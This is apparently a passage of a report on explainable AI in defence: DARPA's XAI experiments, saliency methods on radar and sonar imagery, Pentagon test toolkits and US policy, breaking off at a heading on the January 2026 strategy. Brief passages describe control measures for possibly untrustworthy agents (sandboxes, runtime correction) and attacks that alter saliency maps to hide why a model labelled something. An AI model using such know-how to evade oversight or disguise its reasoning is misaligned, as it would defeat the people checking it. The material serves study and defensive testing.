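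The psychology team reviewed research on how people explain things and proposed a chain of effects. An explanation improves the user's *mental model*, their idea of how the system behaves. A better mental model improves task performance, and experience of both leads the user to trust the system about as much as it deserves. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a user may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or learn something true that doesn't help with the task.

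DARPA chose two problem areas. In data analysis, a model picks out items of interest from images, video and text, and an analyst has to reject the false alarms. In autonomy, software learns to control a vehicle or a character in a game, and an operator has to decide when to use it. Three teams worked on both, three on autonomy alone and five on data analysis alone. Most of their first test problems were civilian, such as cooking videos, Atari games, the strategy game StarCraft II and questions about everyday photographs. The Palo Alto Research Center's simulated drone flights were closer to military work.

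### How the teams measured an explanation

Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions. In the first, people used the new system without its explanations. In the second, they received an explanation with every output, and in the third, only partial explanations. In the fourth, they used a leading conventional system that offered no explanations. A team might have changed the model itself to make it explainable, so if people did better with the new system than with the conventional one, the cause could be the explanations or a better model. The first condition helps to separate the two.

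The evaluators checked each model's accuracy and then judged its explanations by five measures. The right-hand column applies them to the invented vehicle detector.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | The map refers to one vehicle and is legible |
| Satisfaction | The user's own rating | The operator gives the map four out of five |
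| Mental model | Whether the user can predict the system's behaviour in new cases | The operator foresees the wrong label for a lorry on snow |
| Task performance | How well the user does the job | The share of vehicles the operator identifies correctly |
| Appropriate trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system | The operator accepts right labels and rejects wrong ones |

User satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative, since a false explanation can satisfy people as much as a true one.

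Under the 2016 plan, the evaluator would set common problems in the second phase so that teams could be compared. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing problems that the developers and the evaluator selected together. The experiments below use different tasks and measures, so nobody could rank the techniques from their results.

### Oregon State: describing an agent and predicting it

The Oregon State University team worked on *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error. The software, called an agent, tries actions, gains or loses points, and gradually learns to estimate the future score that each action will bring. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. A single number gives no hint of why one action beats another, so the team built an agent that kept a separate estimate for each kind of reward:

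$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future score for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the part that comes from rewards of type $c$, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The interface drew each part as a bar. The agent chose its actions by adding up these same numbers, so the bars had perfect fidelity.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the reward bars on 124 people at the university who had no training in AI. Participants watched the agent play a simple war game. One group saw the bars, another saliency maps, a third both, and a control group neither. At 14 points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its move and any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and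 the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005, so a gap at least this large would arise about once in 200 experiments if the explanations made no difference). Neither kind alone produced a significant gain over the control group. But the bars did expose a fault in the agent, which expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because of the random moves it had made in training. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars.

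No group's predictions improved as the game went on. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. At three of the 14 points, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. One participant in the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with all the maps and bars tried to take account of everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. So an explanation with perfect fidelity helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict what it would do, which is usually the more important of the two for an operator.

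### SRI: predicting when a system will be wrong

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), a team from SRI International and the University of California, San Diego, studied a network that answers questions about photographs, such as what a man in the picture is doing. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, they asked 90 people, in six groups of 15, to predict whether the network would answer correctly. One group saw no explanations. The others saw maps of the network's attention, outlines of the most relevant objects, short texts, or a combination. The participants completed 10,513 trials.

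Participants who saw explanations predicted the network's success or failure more accurately overall, but the gain was statistically significant only in trials where the network was wrong (p < 0.0001, against p = 0.061 where it was right). This is encouraging because operators most need to spot wrong outputs. However, the test seems to have treated every trial as independent, although 15 people produced all 4,124 trials in the control group. This would make the result look more certain than it is.

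However, when the network was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted less accurately. The group that could redraw the network's attention map and see how the answer changed was more confident but less accurate than the other groups that saw explanations. People who received every type of explanation did no better than those who received fewer, and some later complained of too much information or conflicting explanations.

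Two features of the design make it hard to apply the result to the vehicle detector. Participants saw the explanation before the network's answer, whereas an operator would normally see the label and the map together. Several of the explanations also drew on outlines and descriptions that people had added to the photographs by hand, which a new drone picture will not have.

Texas A&M University, another DARPA contractor, worked on news stories. Its paper *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had no AI help, people who saw only a model's verdict, and people who saw the verdict with one of three sets of explanations. The model was right about 74% of the time. Explanations didn't improve people's performance at the task, but they did help people adjust their trust to the model's limits, a step that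 comes after performance in the psychology team's chain.

### Charles River: an agent with nothing to explain

The most awkward finding came from Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts. Its team trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points along the lines of a board and avoids enemies. The agent seemed clever because it would walk towards an enemy and turn away at the last moment. But the team's explanation software could find no sensible reasons for its moves, and the engineers at first assumed that the software was at fault.

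Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, 2021) then removed enemies from the game, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to other positions. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the change should have made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for the situations it met in training and had learned no general rule about enemies. They compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and wouldn't know what to do in another play.

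A better interface would not remove this limit on explainability, because there was no reason of the kind a user would want, such as "to avoid the enemy", to display. The failed explanations were still useful because they prompted the tests that revealed the problem.

The team then designed an interface to show users how fragile the agent was. It plotted the error in the agent's predictions of its future score, and how far the current situation was from anything in its training. It also showed how the agent would fare if someone altered the board. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) reports a test on 18 people, some with the interface and some without. On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without, a significant difference. Average trust was 3.32 with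 explanations and 2.60 without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.058), although the paper's abstract says it was. People with explanations were only slightly better at predicting how the agent would perform.

Even the acceptance result is weaker than it looks, because the questions were about whether the interface helped people understand the agent, and the comparison group's interface offered no explanations. It is also unclear whether higher trust would have been a success, since the agent failed whenever the game changed slightly. An interface that raises acceptance without improving users' ability to predict the agent's behaviour would help get software adopted but would not help people use it better.

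A later experiment went better. Participants defended a base in a simplified version of StarCraft II and could hand some of their soldiers to an AI helper. The researchers had planted failures in the helper so that it performed badly in about a third of the rounds. One rule made it stop shooting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After studying explanations of recorded games, participants understood the helper better and scored more points, while the team found no significant improvement without explanations. Some participants learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep working.

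Druce and colleagues' summary of this study does not give the number of participants. The conditions also made the task easier for participants. An experimenter led them through the interface and had them read explanations aloud, and the faults followed rules that could be stated in a sentence. An earlier version with a more complicated game had failed because an hour was too short to teach a non-expert everything the helper might do.

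The same study shows that a wrong mental model can be hard to correct. Participants said that the helper was "scared of the big enemies", or credited it with tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is harder to predict.

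### What the programme's managers concluded

Gunning and three colleagues published the programme's own account, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective*, in the journal *Applied AI Letters* in 2021. They report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that gave only decisions. Preference, however, is the weakest of the five measures. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could worsen it. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The managers found no single technique that suited every user and purpose.

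The experiments above fit this account fairly well. SRI's participants benefited most from explanations when the network was wrong, but the explanations they liked best misled them in those cases.

The managers moved away from the 2016 premise about accuracy. They still saw a natural tension between accuracy and explainability, but reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a network to produce explanations as well as answers gives it extra guidance about what to learn. They said researchers still had to establish when explainability improves performance.

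The managers' claim is about deep networks that also learn to explain themselves, while Rudin's is about readable models that replace deep networks. Either claim could be true without the other. Neither supports a general rule that explainability requires giving up accuracy, and Gunning and Aha had already called their version of the well-known trade-off chart "notional". After the programme ended, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, still used the trade-off framing, describing the aim as a set of options across a "performance-versus-explainability trade space".

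### Influence in both directions

Explainable AI predates DARPA's programme. LIME existed before the first contract, and SHAP appeared in the year that work began. The Raytheon BBN team, which included researchers from Georgia Tech, used Grad-CAM. Charles River's Amidar agent ran on an algorithm from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. When Charles River's team tried a newer DeepMind algorithm on more complex games, it could not afford the computing.

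The programme contributed money, a shared vocabulary and an insistence on testing explanations with people. Its contracts supported research groups at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and elsewhere for four years, and many of their results appeared in the open literature. The call for proposals strongly encouraged open-source licences, which let companies reuse the software. The timing alone doesn't establish how much DARPA influenced the toolkits from Google, Microsoft and IBM, since customers and regulators were also asking those firms for explanations.

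Defence research now relies more on industry. In January 2026 DARPA convened eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. In the report that followed, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA promises university researchers access to models and computing on the scale of the largest companies. It also hopes to persuade those companies to invest in problems that offer no immediate profit.

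### What DARPA has asked for since

In later programmes, DARPA has sought explanations that someone can check, or safeguards that don't depend on explanations. One of these programmes, CLARA, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions through explicit logical steps. Proposals must demonstrate "logical explainability", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA noted in 2016 that early AI systems could print a trace of their reasoning but were too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. CLARA partly revives their approach, in the hope that machine learning can supply what they lacked.

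For another programme, SABER, DARPA wants a team to test AI-enabled ground vehicles and helicopters as an enemy would, using physical objects, cyber attacks, electronic warfare and inputs designed to fool the model. The team would then assess the effect on operations. To test the vehicle detector, it might spread white sheeting around a lorry and see whether the label changed. This could show that the detector is easy to fool, even if nobody explained why.

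AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the US National Science Foundation and a federal AI standards centre, again makes explanation a direct research goal. It sets 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA expects to pay $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year, compared with four years for the 2017 contracts.

Its first challenge states that many current methods offer only correlations, of the form "this feature mattered". This is a little unfair to masking methods, which change the input and measure the effect, but they don't identify which mechanism inside the network produced the score, or how that mechanism will behave under stress. The new research is meant to produce claims about such mechanisms that testers can try to disprove. For example, someone might claim that a particular internal signal responds to white ground and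 raises the armour score. A tester could suppress the signal and see whether the network still labelled lorries on snow as armour.

Other challenges reflect how AI has changed since 2016. AI agents now carry out long series of actions, planning, using other software and updating their own memory. An operator may need to know why an agent took a whole sequence of steps, and the cause of a failure may be many steps earlier. DARPA wants tools that can trace such failures, including some that work without access to the model's internal workings. It also wants software that writes explanations automatically for different users, but warns that this could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. Each explanation would therefore need continuous checking.

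The control challenges rely least on explanation. DARPA asks for models that detect when they are uncertain and pause for guidance, and for software that corrects an agent as it runs. It also asks for *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, and tells designers to assume the agent may be untrustworthy. A sandbox could contain an agent whose reasoning nobody understands, but it would not stop a detector from mistaking a farm lorry for an armoured vehicle.

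## What changes when the methods meet military data and conditions

Most of the experiments described so far used everyday photographs, news stories or games. The vehicle detector would have to work with a military sensor and a small computer while people try to fool it. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term *military delta* for the difference between the conditions a civil product is designed for and those of military use.

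JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, requires a team that buys a civil robot or autonomous system containing AI to identify the "military delta" between civil and military use. The team must then test how far performance drops outside the "possibly benign" conditions of the original design, and look for new risks, especially from an enemy. For software that only provides information, the directive only recommends that teams identify the operational design domain. But if an AI's performance was demonstrated in a different setting from the final system, the team must analyse the differences, including changes to the computer or the inputs.

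These clauses cover the AI's performance but not its explanations, which can also get worse. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) write that explainability in object detection "often degrades under data shift", which happens when new pictures differ from the training pictures. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, but their article gives no figures. If the ministry replaced the drone's camera with a radar and retrained the detector, an accuracy test would not show whether the saliency maps were still reliable.

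### Pictures that are hard to read

Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. It works at night and through cloud. A vehicle typically appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal surfaces reflect the pulses, next to a dark shadow where the pulses didn't reach. Sonar uses sound to make similar pictures of the seabed. Infrared cameras record heat, so a tank with a warm engine looks different from the same tank after a cold night.

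An operator can see whether a saliency map on a photograph marks the turret or the snow, but on a radar image the map may mark three bright points, and someone without training has little chance of telling which part of the vehicle produced them. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that a radar analyst could readily learn from such maps in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. A commander or lawyer would probably need an analyst to interpret them.

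Explanation software also needs a value to represent an absent feature, and several methods use black. In a radar image, black means that no echo returned, and shadows also appear black. Blacking out a patch could therefore add a false shadow instead of removing information. In an infrared image that shows heat as white, it would add a cold object.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline would also give a real shadow almost no credit, even though shadows can help identify a vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network identified 77% of military vehicles from their radar shadows alone.

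### Radar networks that recognise the ground

Radar researchers have long known of a fault similar to the detector's reliance on snow. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures from DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, as a key benchmark for the past three decades. The pictures show ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks label about 99% of the test pictures correctly, but the training and test pictures show the same ground. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy, and the maps indicated that the network relied on the ground for six of the ten types.

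Shaya measured the problem without saliency maps, by blanking out a square around the vehicle in every picture and training a network on what remained. Shaya trained another network on the square alone, which still included a little ground, and then repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The table gives the share of test pictures labelled correctly, averaged over three training runs.

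| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 74.9% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network labelled 73.3% of MSTAR images correctly even when it was given only a 16-pixel border of each one. When Shaya trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on new scenes of factories, towns and woodland, hiding the ground raised accuracy by eight points, so information that had helped in familiar places was now causing errors.

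Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of picture, so the ground-only figures show how much the ground reveals about the vehicle type. They don't prove that a network trained on whole pictures relies on the ground. The Grad-CAM maps are more direct evidence that it does, though they are coarse, and the results in new scenes also suggest it.

Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, whereas the original was first trained on photographs. In familiar scenes, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher than the original on the ground alone. A buyer who compared only the usual accuracy figures would have missed this difference, because the two networks were about equally accurate on whole images.

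The test takes only two extra training runs, but the buyer needs the training pictures and a network it can retrain. Without both, it can only test the finished product on partly blanked pictures. In another MSTAR study that Shaya cites, removing the ground from the pictures lowered a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%. The blank areas may have caused some of that fall if the training pictures had none.

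The ground in MSTAR images can be used to identify the vehicles, but it is still unclear why, because the relevant details of how the images were collected are not public. A saliency map can show that a classifier relies on the ground, but it can't provide those missing details.

### Maps that look right

If a network may be classifying radar images by the ground around the target, researchers can't judge an explanation method by whether its maps land on the target. In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images from Gaofen-3, a Chinese radar satellite. They used 1,000 images each of container ships, bulk carriers, oil tankers and aircraft, keeping a fifth for testing. They then compared six saliency methods by eye on 14 images. Grad-CAM's highlights spread too widely and sometimes fell on the background,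 which they attributed to the way radar forms images. The highlights from their own method, MS-CAM, covered almost the whole target and picked out details such as a ship's bow and stern.

Given Shaya's results, a map that marks the background may correctly show what the network used. MS-CAM multiplies the network's feature maps by the picture, which favours areas with strong echoes. A ship on dark water therefore tends to stand out even if the network relied on something else, and a shadow almost disappears. Sun and colleagues report no test of fidelity, so their comparison mainly shows which maps look most convincing.

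LayerCAM, another of the six methods, did badly in a basic check of fidelity. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that after researchers damaged a network until it could no longer classify anything, LayerCAM's maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. The maps mostly reflected the structure of the image. The check didn't use radar images, so anyone who proposes LayerCAM for radar should repeat the check on them.

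Bauer and colleagues argue that an attribution map may be valid even if it surprises an expert, because networks learn in unpredictable ways. They trained six networks on simulated radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle and tested them on real ones, where accuracy ranged from 87% to 94%. They then made attribution maps for 400 pictures and measured separately how faithful the maps were, how stable they were under small changes to the picture, and how well they matched the vehicle. The results varied with the network, the method and the measure, so a good score for one combination is little evidence of a good score for another.

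### Sonar and the seabed

Sonar networks can rely on the seabed in the same way. Basha and Nambiar (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification*, trained a network on about 2,500 real and simulated pictures of ships, aircraft, mines, people and empty seabed. It labelled 99% of the test pictures correctly, but LIME's highlights showed that it depended strongly on seabed texture. They retrained the network with a penalty that pushed its internal representations of objects away from those of empty seabed. Accuracy stayed at 99%, the network recognised 83 of 84 aircraft instead of 81, and LIME's highlights moved towards the objects.

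The fault is plausible, but the evidence that retraining fixed it is weak. Basha and Nambiar judged the maps by eye, after tuning LIME to highlight distinguishing features. They also took the test and training pictures from the same collections. A test on an unfamiliar seabed, like Shaya's change of scene, would show whether the new network had improved.

Van Looy (2025), in *Can we trust this prediction*, a Belgian master's thesis on finding mines with sonar, measured fidelity. A common test removes the pixels that a map marks as most important and checks how quickly the model's score falls. On 20 pictures, LIME did worse than Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a slower relative of Grad-CAM that runs the network many times. All three methods gave more faithful maps for an accurate network than for a less accurate one. This suggests that explanations may be least reliable for the models that most need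 checking, but the evidence is weak because Van Looy compared only two networks.

Basha and Nambiar cite mine warfare research with a different ranking, in which methods that alter the image, such as LIME, outperformed gradient methods. A navy would therefore have to compare methods on images from its own sonar.

According to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), Grad-CAM and integrated gradients give noisy, unreliable explanations of raw underwater sound because the signal oscillates quickly. Counterfactuals are also difficult because a slightly altered signal may not correspond to anything that could happen in the sea.

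### Scarce and secret data

A company can usually collect more pictures of lorries, but an army may have only a few of an enemy's newest tank. Shaya tested the effect of such gaps with a radar network that learned 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and ten other types from only the first. At the second angle, 45 degrees steeper, the network recognised the ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without pictures of any type from that angle. It misidentified 89.5% of their pictures as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to treat the steeper angle itself as a sign of those types.

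A saliency map for one of these errors could highlight the vehicle and look reassuring. Shaya's remedy doesn't need an explanation method. The software has the angle of each picture, so it can refer the case to an analyst when the nearest training pictures of a candidate vehicle were taken from a very different angle.

Scarce data also limits testing. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide deck from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), warns testers that they will almost certainly split their data wrongly between training and testing at first. It advises them to save some data for later, which is hard with only a few dozen pictures of a vehicle.

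Armed forces can fill some gaps in their data with simulated images. The UK directive advises teams to validate these images from the AI's point of view, because a model may respond to features that a person would not. Attribution maps might help, for instance by showing that a network relies on an artefact of the simulator.

Secrecy limits who can examine a model. Under the directive, a model trained on classified data is classified at least as highly as the data, and combining data can raise the classification. A supplier might therefore be unable to examine the cases in which its own product failed.

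### An enemy who alters the scene

Military products have to cope with deliberate deception as well as the bad weather that civil products face. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists camouflage, smoke and obstructions among the conditions that can degrade vision models. A saliency map may help a tester notice that a detector is responding to a decoy. But the map comes from the same picture and network as the label, so an attack on one can affect the other. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites research in which imperceptible changes altered saliency maps.

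An enemy who could make such changes might be able to hide the real reason for a label. The enemy would probably need to control the pixels, for example by breaking into the system. Producing the same effect with paint or foil, at changing distances and angles, would be much harder.

Researchers have also used attribution to defend against adversarial perturbations. *XAI-Driven Resilient Image Classification in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes a system that uses SHAP to select features so that aircraft recognition in aerial or satellite images is harder to fool.

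### Small computers and closed models

Masking methods are too slow for live video even on a powerful graphics processor, and a drone's own computer is usually weaker. The drone could send its pictures to a larger computer on the ground, but an enemy might jam the link.

Engineers often shrink a network to fit a small computer, for instance by rounding its weights. Maps made from the full network in a laboratory then describe a slightly different model from the one on the drone. Updates cause a similar problem, because engineers who check an explanation method against one version of a model may need to repeat the check for the next. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a mismatch between platforms that governments buy over decades and AI models that must change within days or hours.

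Vendor secrecy makes the shortage of computing power harder to work around, because it rules out the faster white-box methods. Lindelauf and Meerveld write that companies able to build advanced systems often don't make them explainable, or keep their methods secret to protect a commercial advantage. They suggest that vendors keep such systems closed to the market but let trusted government partners inspect them under strict contracts.

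The UK directive requires the person responsible for the risk to have enough information about an existing model's assumptions, known errors and intended conditions before a team reuses it. The supplier may not have all of this information, because most developers build on other people's software and data. A buyer can still look for faults without it, but *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that people need a lot of time to learn anything useful from saliency maps. It proposes using models that connect pictures with text to find patterns of error automatically.

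### From DARPA's programme to Pentagon test software

XAITK, the toolkit that came out of DARPA's programme, is the clearest case of explanation methods moving from research into military testing. Kitware, a US software company that took part in the programme, says it built the first version during a one-year follow-on project and made it free and open-source. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, describes the part that draws saliency maps. In 2021 Kitware was discussing the toolkit's use with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which later became part of CDAO.

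CDAO now includes the toolkit in JATIC, a collection of software for testing AI models. According to the slides, the toolkit makes saliency maps with both black-box and white-box methods. JATIC tests models separately from the weapons and crews that will use them, beginning with image classification and object detection. CDAO chose this scope partly so the same tools could serve many missions.

The intended users had changed from analysts and operators to testers. This makes sense because, in DARPA's experiments, explanations had helped to expose faults.

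XAITK's *JATIC*, a page of technical documentation, describes how the developers made the toolkit work with the standard interface that JATIC tools use to connect to models. XAITK had its own interface, and rewriting the toolkit to match the standard would have broken programs that already used it, so the developers wrote a wrapper, a layer of code that translates between the two. This was fairly simple for detectors, but the standard allowed classifiers to return either probabilities or raw scores. The toolkit needs probabilities, so the wrapper has to check which it has received and convert raw scores. Different models also returned results in different data formats.

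The documentation describes no changes for radar, infrared or sonar. The work made programs compatible with each other, but testers still have to decide what a blanked-out patch represents in their sensor's data.

Another JATIC tool, Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit, addresses the differences between military and commercial use more directly. It alters pictures to imitate realistic operating conditions. OpenTeams lists it in a package with XAITK and DataEval. DataEval looks for correlations in a dataset that could teach a model a shortcut. For example, it might flag that armour and snow usually appear together in the detector's training photographs, and a tester could then use XAITK to check whether the network relies on the snow.

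In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue this work in JATIC's second phase, after an earlier $1.7 million Pentagon contract for test tools. The new contract suggests the Pentagon wanted to keep the tools, but it is weak evidence that they work well. CDAO's slides don't name any military model that testers examined with XAITK, or any fault that its maps revealed.

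### Commercial libraries in defence testing

Purchases of finished commercial explanation or monitoring products are harder to trace in public documents than the use of software that companies give away. JATIC's list of tools includes IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of methods for attacking and defending machine-learning models. A tester can use it to measure how easily an enemy could fool a detector, but it doesn't explain a model's outputs. CDAO lists it as existing open-source software, and the slides don't report any changes to it or results from using it.

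Sandia's radar experiment used Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods, and Quantus, a library of tests for attribution maps. Bauer and colleagues wrote three of the measures themselves but otherwise adapted little, and they ran both libraries with default settings. They say further research is needed to find the best settings for radar, which may depend on the dataset and the model.

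## Who sets explainability requirements in the United States

JATIC gives the Pentagon's testers software for drawing saliency maps, but nobody has to draw one unless a law, an order or a contract requires it. Most American rules on explainability come from the Pentagon itself, and how binding they are varies widely. The Pentagon cannot set aside an act of Congress, but the Secretary of Defense can rewrite a directive or a memo, and project staff can ignore a voluntary toolkit. Suppliers generally have to follow the Pentagon's policies only as far as their contracts require.

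| Text | Who must follow it | What it requires that bears on explanation | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | The whole department, for all AI | Understanding among relevant staff, and auditable documents | The Secretary |
| Responsible AI pathway, 2022 | The offices to which it assigns tasks | Training, monitoring and confidence figures | The department's leaders |
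| Weapons directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Everyone in the department who develops, approves or uses the weapons it covers | The same as the principles, plus technology that relevant staff can explain | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent |
| Responsible AI toolkit, 2023 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Self-assessment and records | No waiver needed |
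| Acts of Congress | The Secretary | Reports, notifications and a framework for assessing models | Congress |
| AI strategy memo, January 2026 | The whole department | Nothing on explanation | The Secretary |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Defence and intelligence agencies | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI | The president |

### The 2020 principles

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles requiring the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability principle is the closest to explainability. Under it, relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

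The supplier of the vehicle detector could probably satisfy this with a list of the training photographs, a record of how its engineers built the network, and a course for the officers in charge, without anyone having to explain why the detector labelled a particular lorry "armoured".

The words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave open how much people must understand, and which people. The advisory board that proposed the principles in 2019 used the phrase "technical experts". The department's phrase, "relevant personnel", could include operators but doesn't have to.

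### The weapons directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department last revised it in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, any AI in an autonomous weapon, or in a semi-autonomous one (which attacks only targets that an operator has selected), must be consistent with the ethical principles. A reviewer can therefore ask about traceability, one of those principles, before approving a weapons project.

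The directive also goes further than the principles by requiring designers to use technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the harm a mistaken attack could do. This is probably the clearest demand for explainability in American military policy. However, it requires staff to be able to explain the technology and its data, not each output. An engineer who could describe how the team trained the vehicle detector might satisfy the clause without being able to account for any single label. Another clause requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, and a red box marked "armoured" could meet that requirement.

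The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts. A similar panel must approve each weapon again before it is fielded. The directive exempts some types from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences against incoming attacks.

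The rules for the vehicle detector depend on the system it is used in. In a munition that picks its own targets, it would go through the senior review. In a munition that waits for an operator to choose, it would be subject to the design rules but not the review. If it only labelled video for intelligence analysts, it would probably not count as part of a weapon, and the directive would not cover it. Some of the most widely used military AI falls into this last group, even though an analyst's report can lead to a strike.

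*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) criticizes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because the label determines which projects face the senior review.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision turned a vague review process into a clear procedure without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. Michael Klare, a critic of these weapons at the Arms Control Association, which campaigns on weapons policy, thought the revision was meant to encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead, because they would now know which criteria they had to satisfy.

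### The pathway and its toolkit

The Pentagon calls its efforts to put the 2020 principles into practice *Responsible AI*. A May 2021 memo from the Deputy Secretary of Defense set six tenets: governance, trust among the troops who use AI, product development and buying, requirements, partnerships, and the workforce. In 2022 the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort, which it assigned to offices across the department.

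The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) issues guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out and find the people and money themselves.

The tenet on trust comes closest to addressing explainability. It calls for testing that includes real-time monitoring, "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback. A confidence score rates a model's output but doesn't explain it. If the vehicle detector misidentified a lorry on snow and gave the result a high score, the score would only make the error more convincing.

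The tenet on requirements may have more effect. Before the Pentagon buys a system, its staff write down what the system must do, and suppliers and testers work from that document. If the document doesn't require records, monitoring or explanations, the supplier has little reason to provide them and the testers have no standard to test against.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the 2021 text setting out the tenets is a memo and "not a department instruction", although the department has signalled that people should implement it (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

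CDAO released the toolkit in November 2023. It takes a project team through a series of assessments, from identifying risks to monitoring the finished system, including a stage called "log for traceability". Using the toolkit properly would leave a good record for an investigator, but teams can skip it if they are short of time.

### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly regulated military AI by requiring policies and reports. The defence authorisation act for 2019 required the Department of Defense to put one senior official in charge of coordinating AI, including its ethical and legal policies. The act for 2021 required an assessment of whether the department had the expertise and resources to buy ethically and responsibly developed AI. Under the act for 2024, the Secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of changing directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires annual reports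 until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The act for 2026 deals more directly with the models themselves. It orders the department to form a team to oversee them and to produce, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing them, with standards for areas such as performance, testing, security and documentation. The framework could include a standard for explanations, but the act emphasizes documentation, much like the 2020 principles.

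None of these provisions entitles an operator, a commander or an investigator to know why a system produced an output. Pentagon officials can waive the principles and the directive, but they can waive these provisions only if the act allows it. This limit became more important in January 2026.

### The January 2026 strategy

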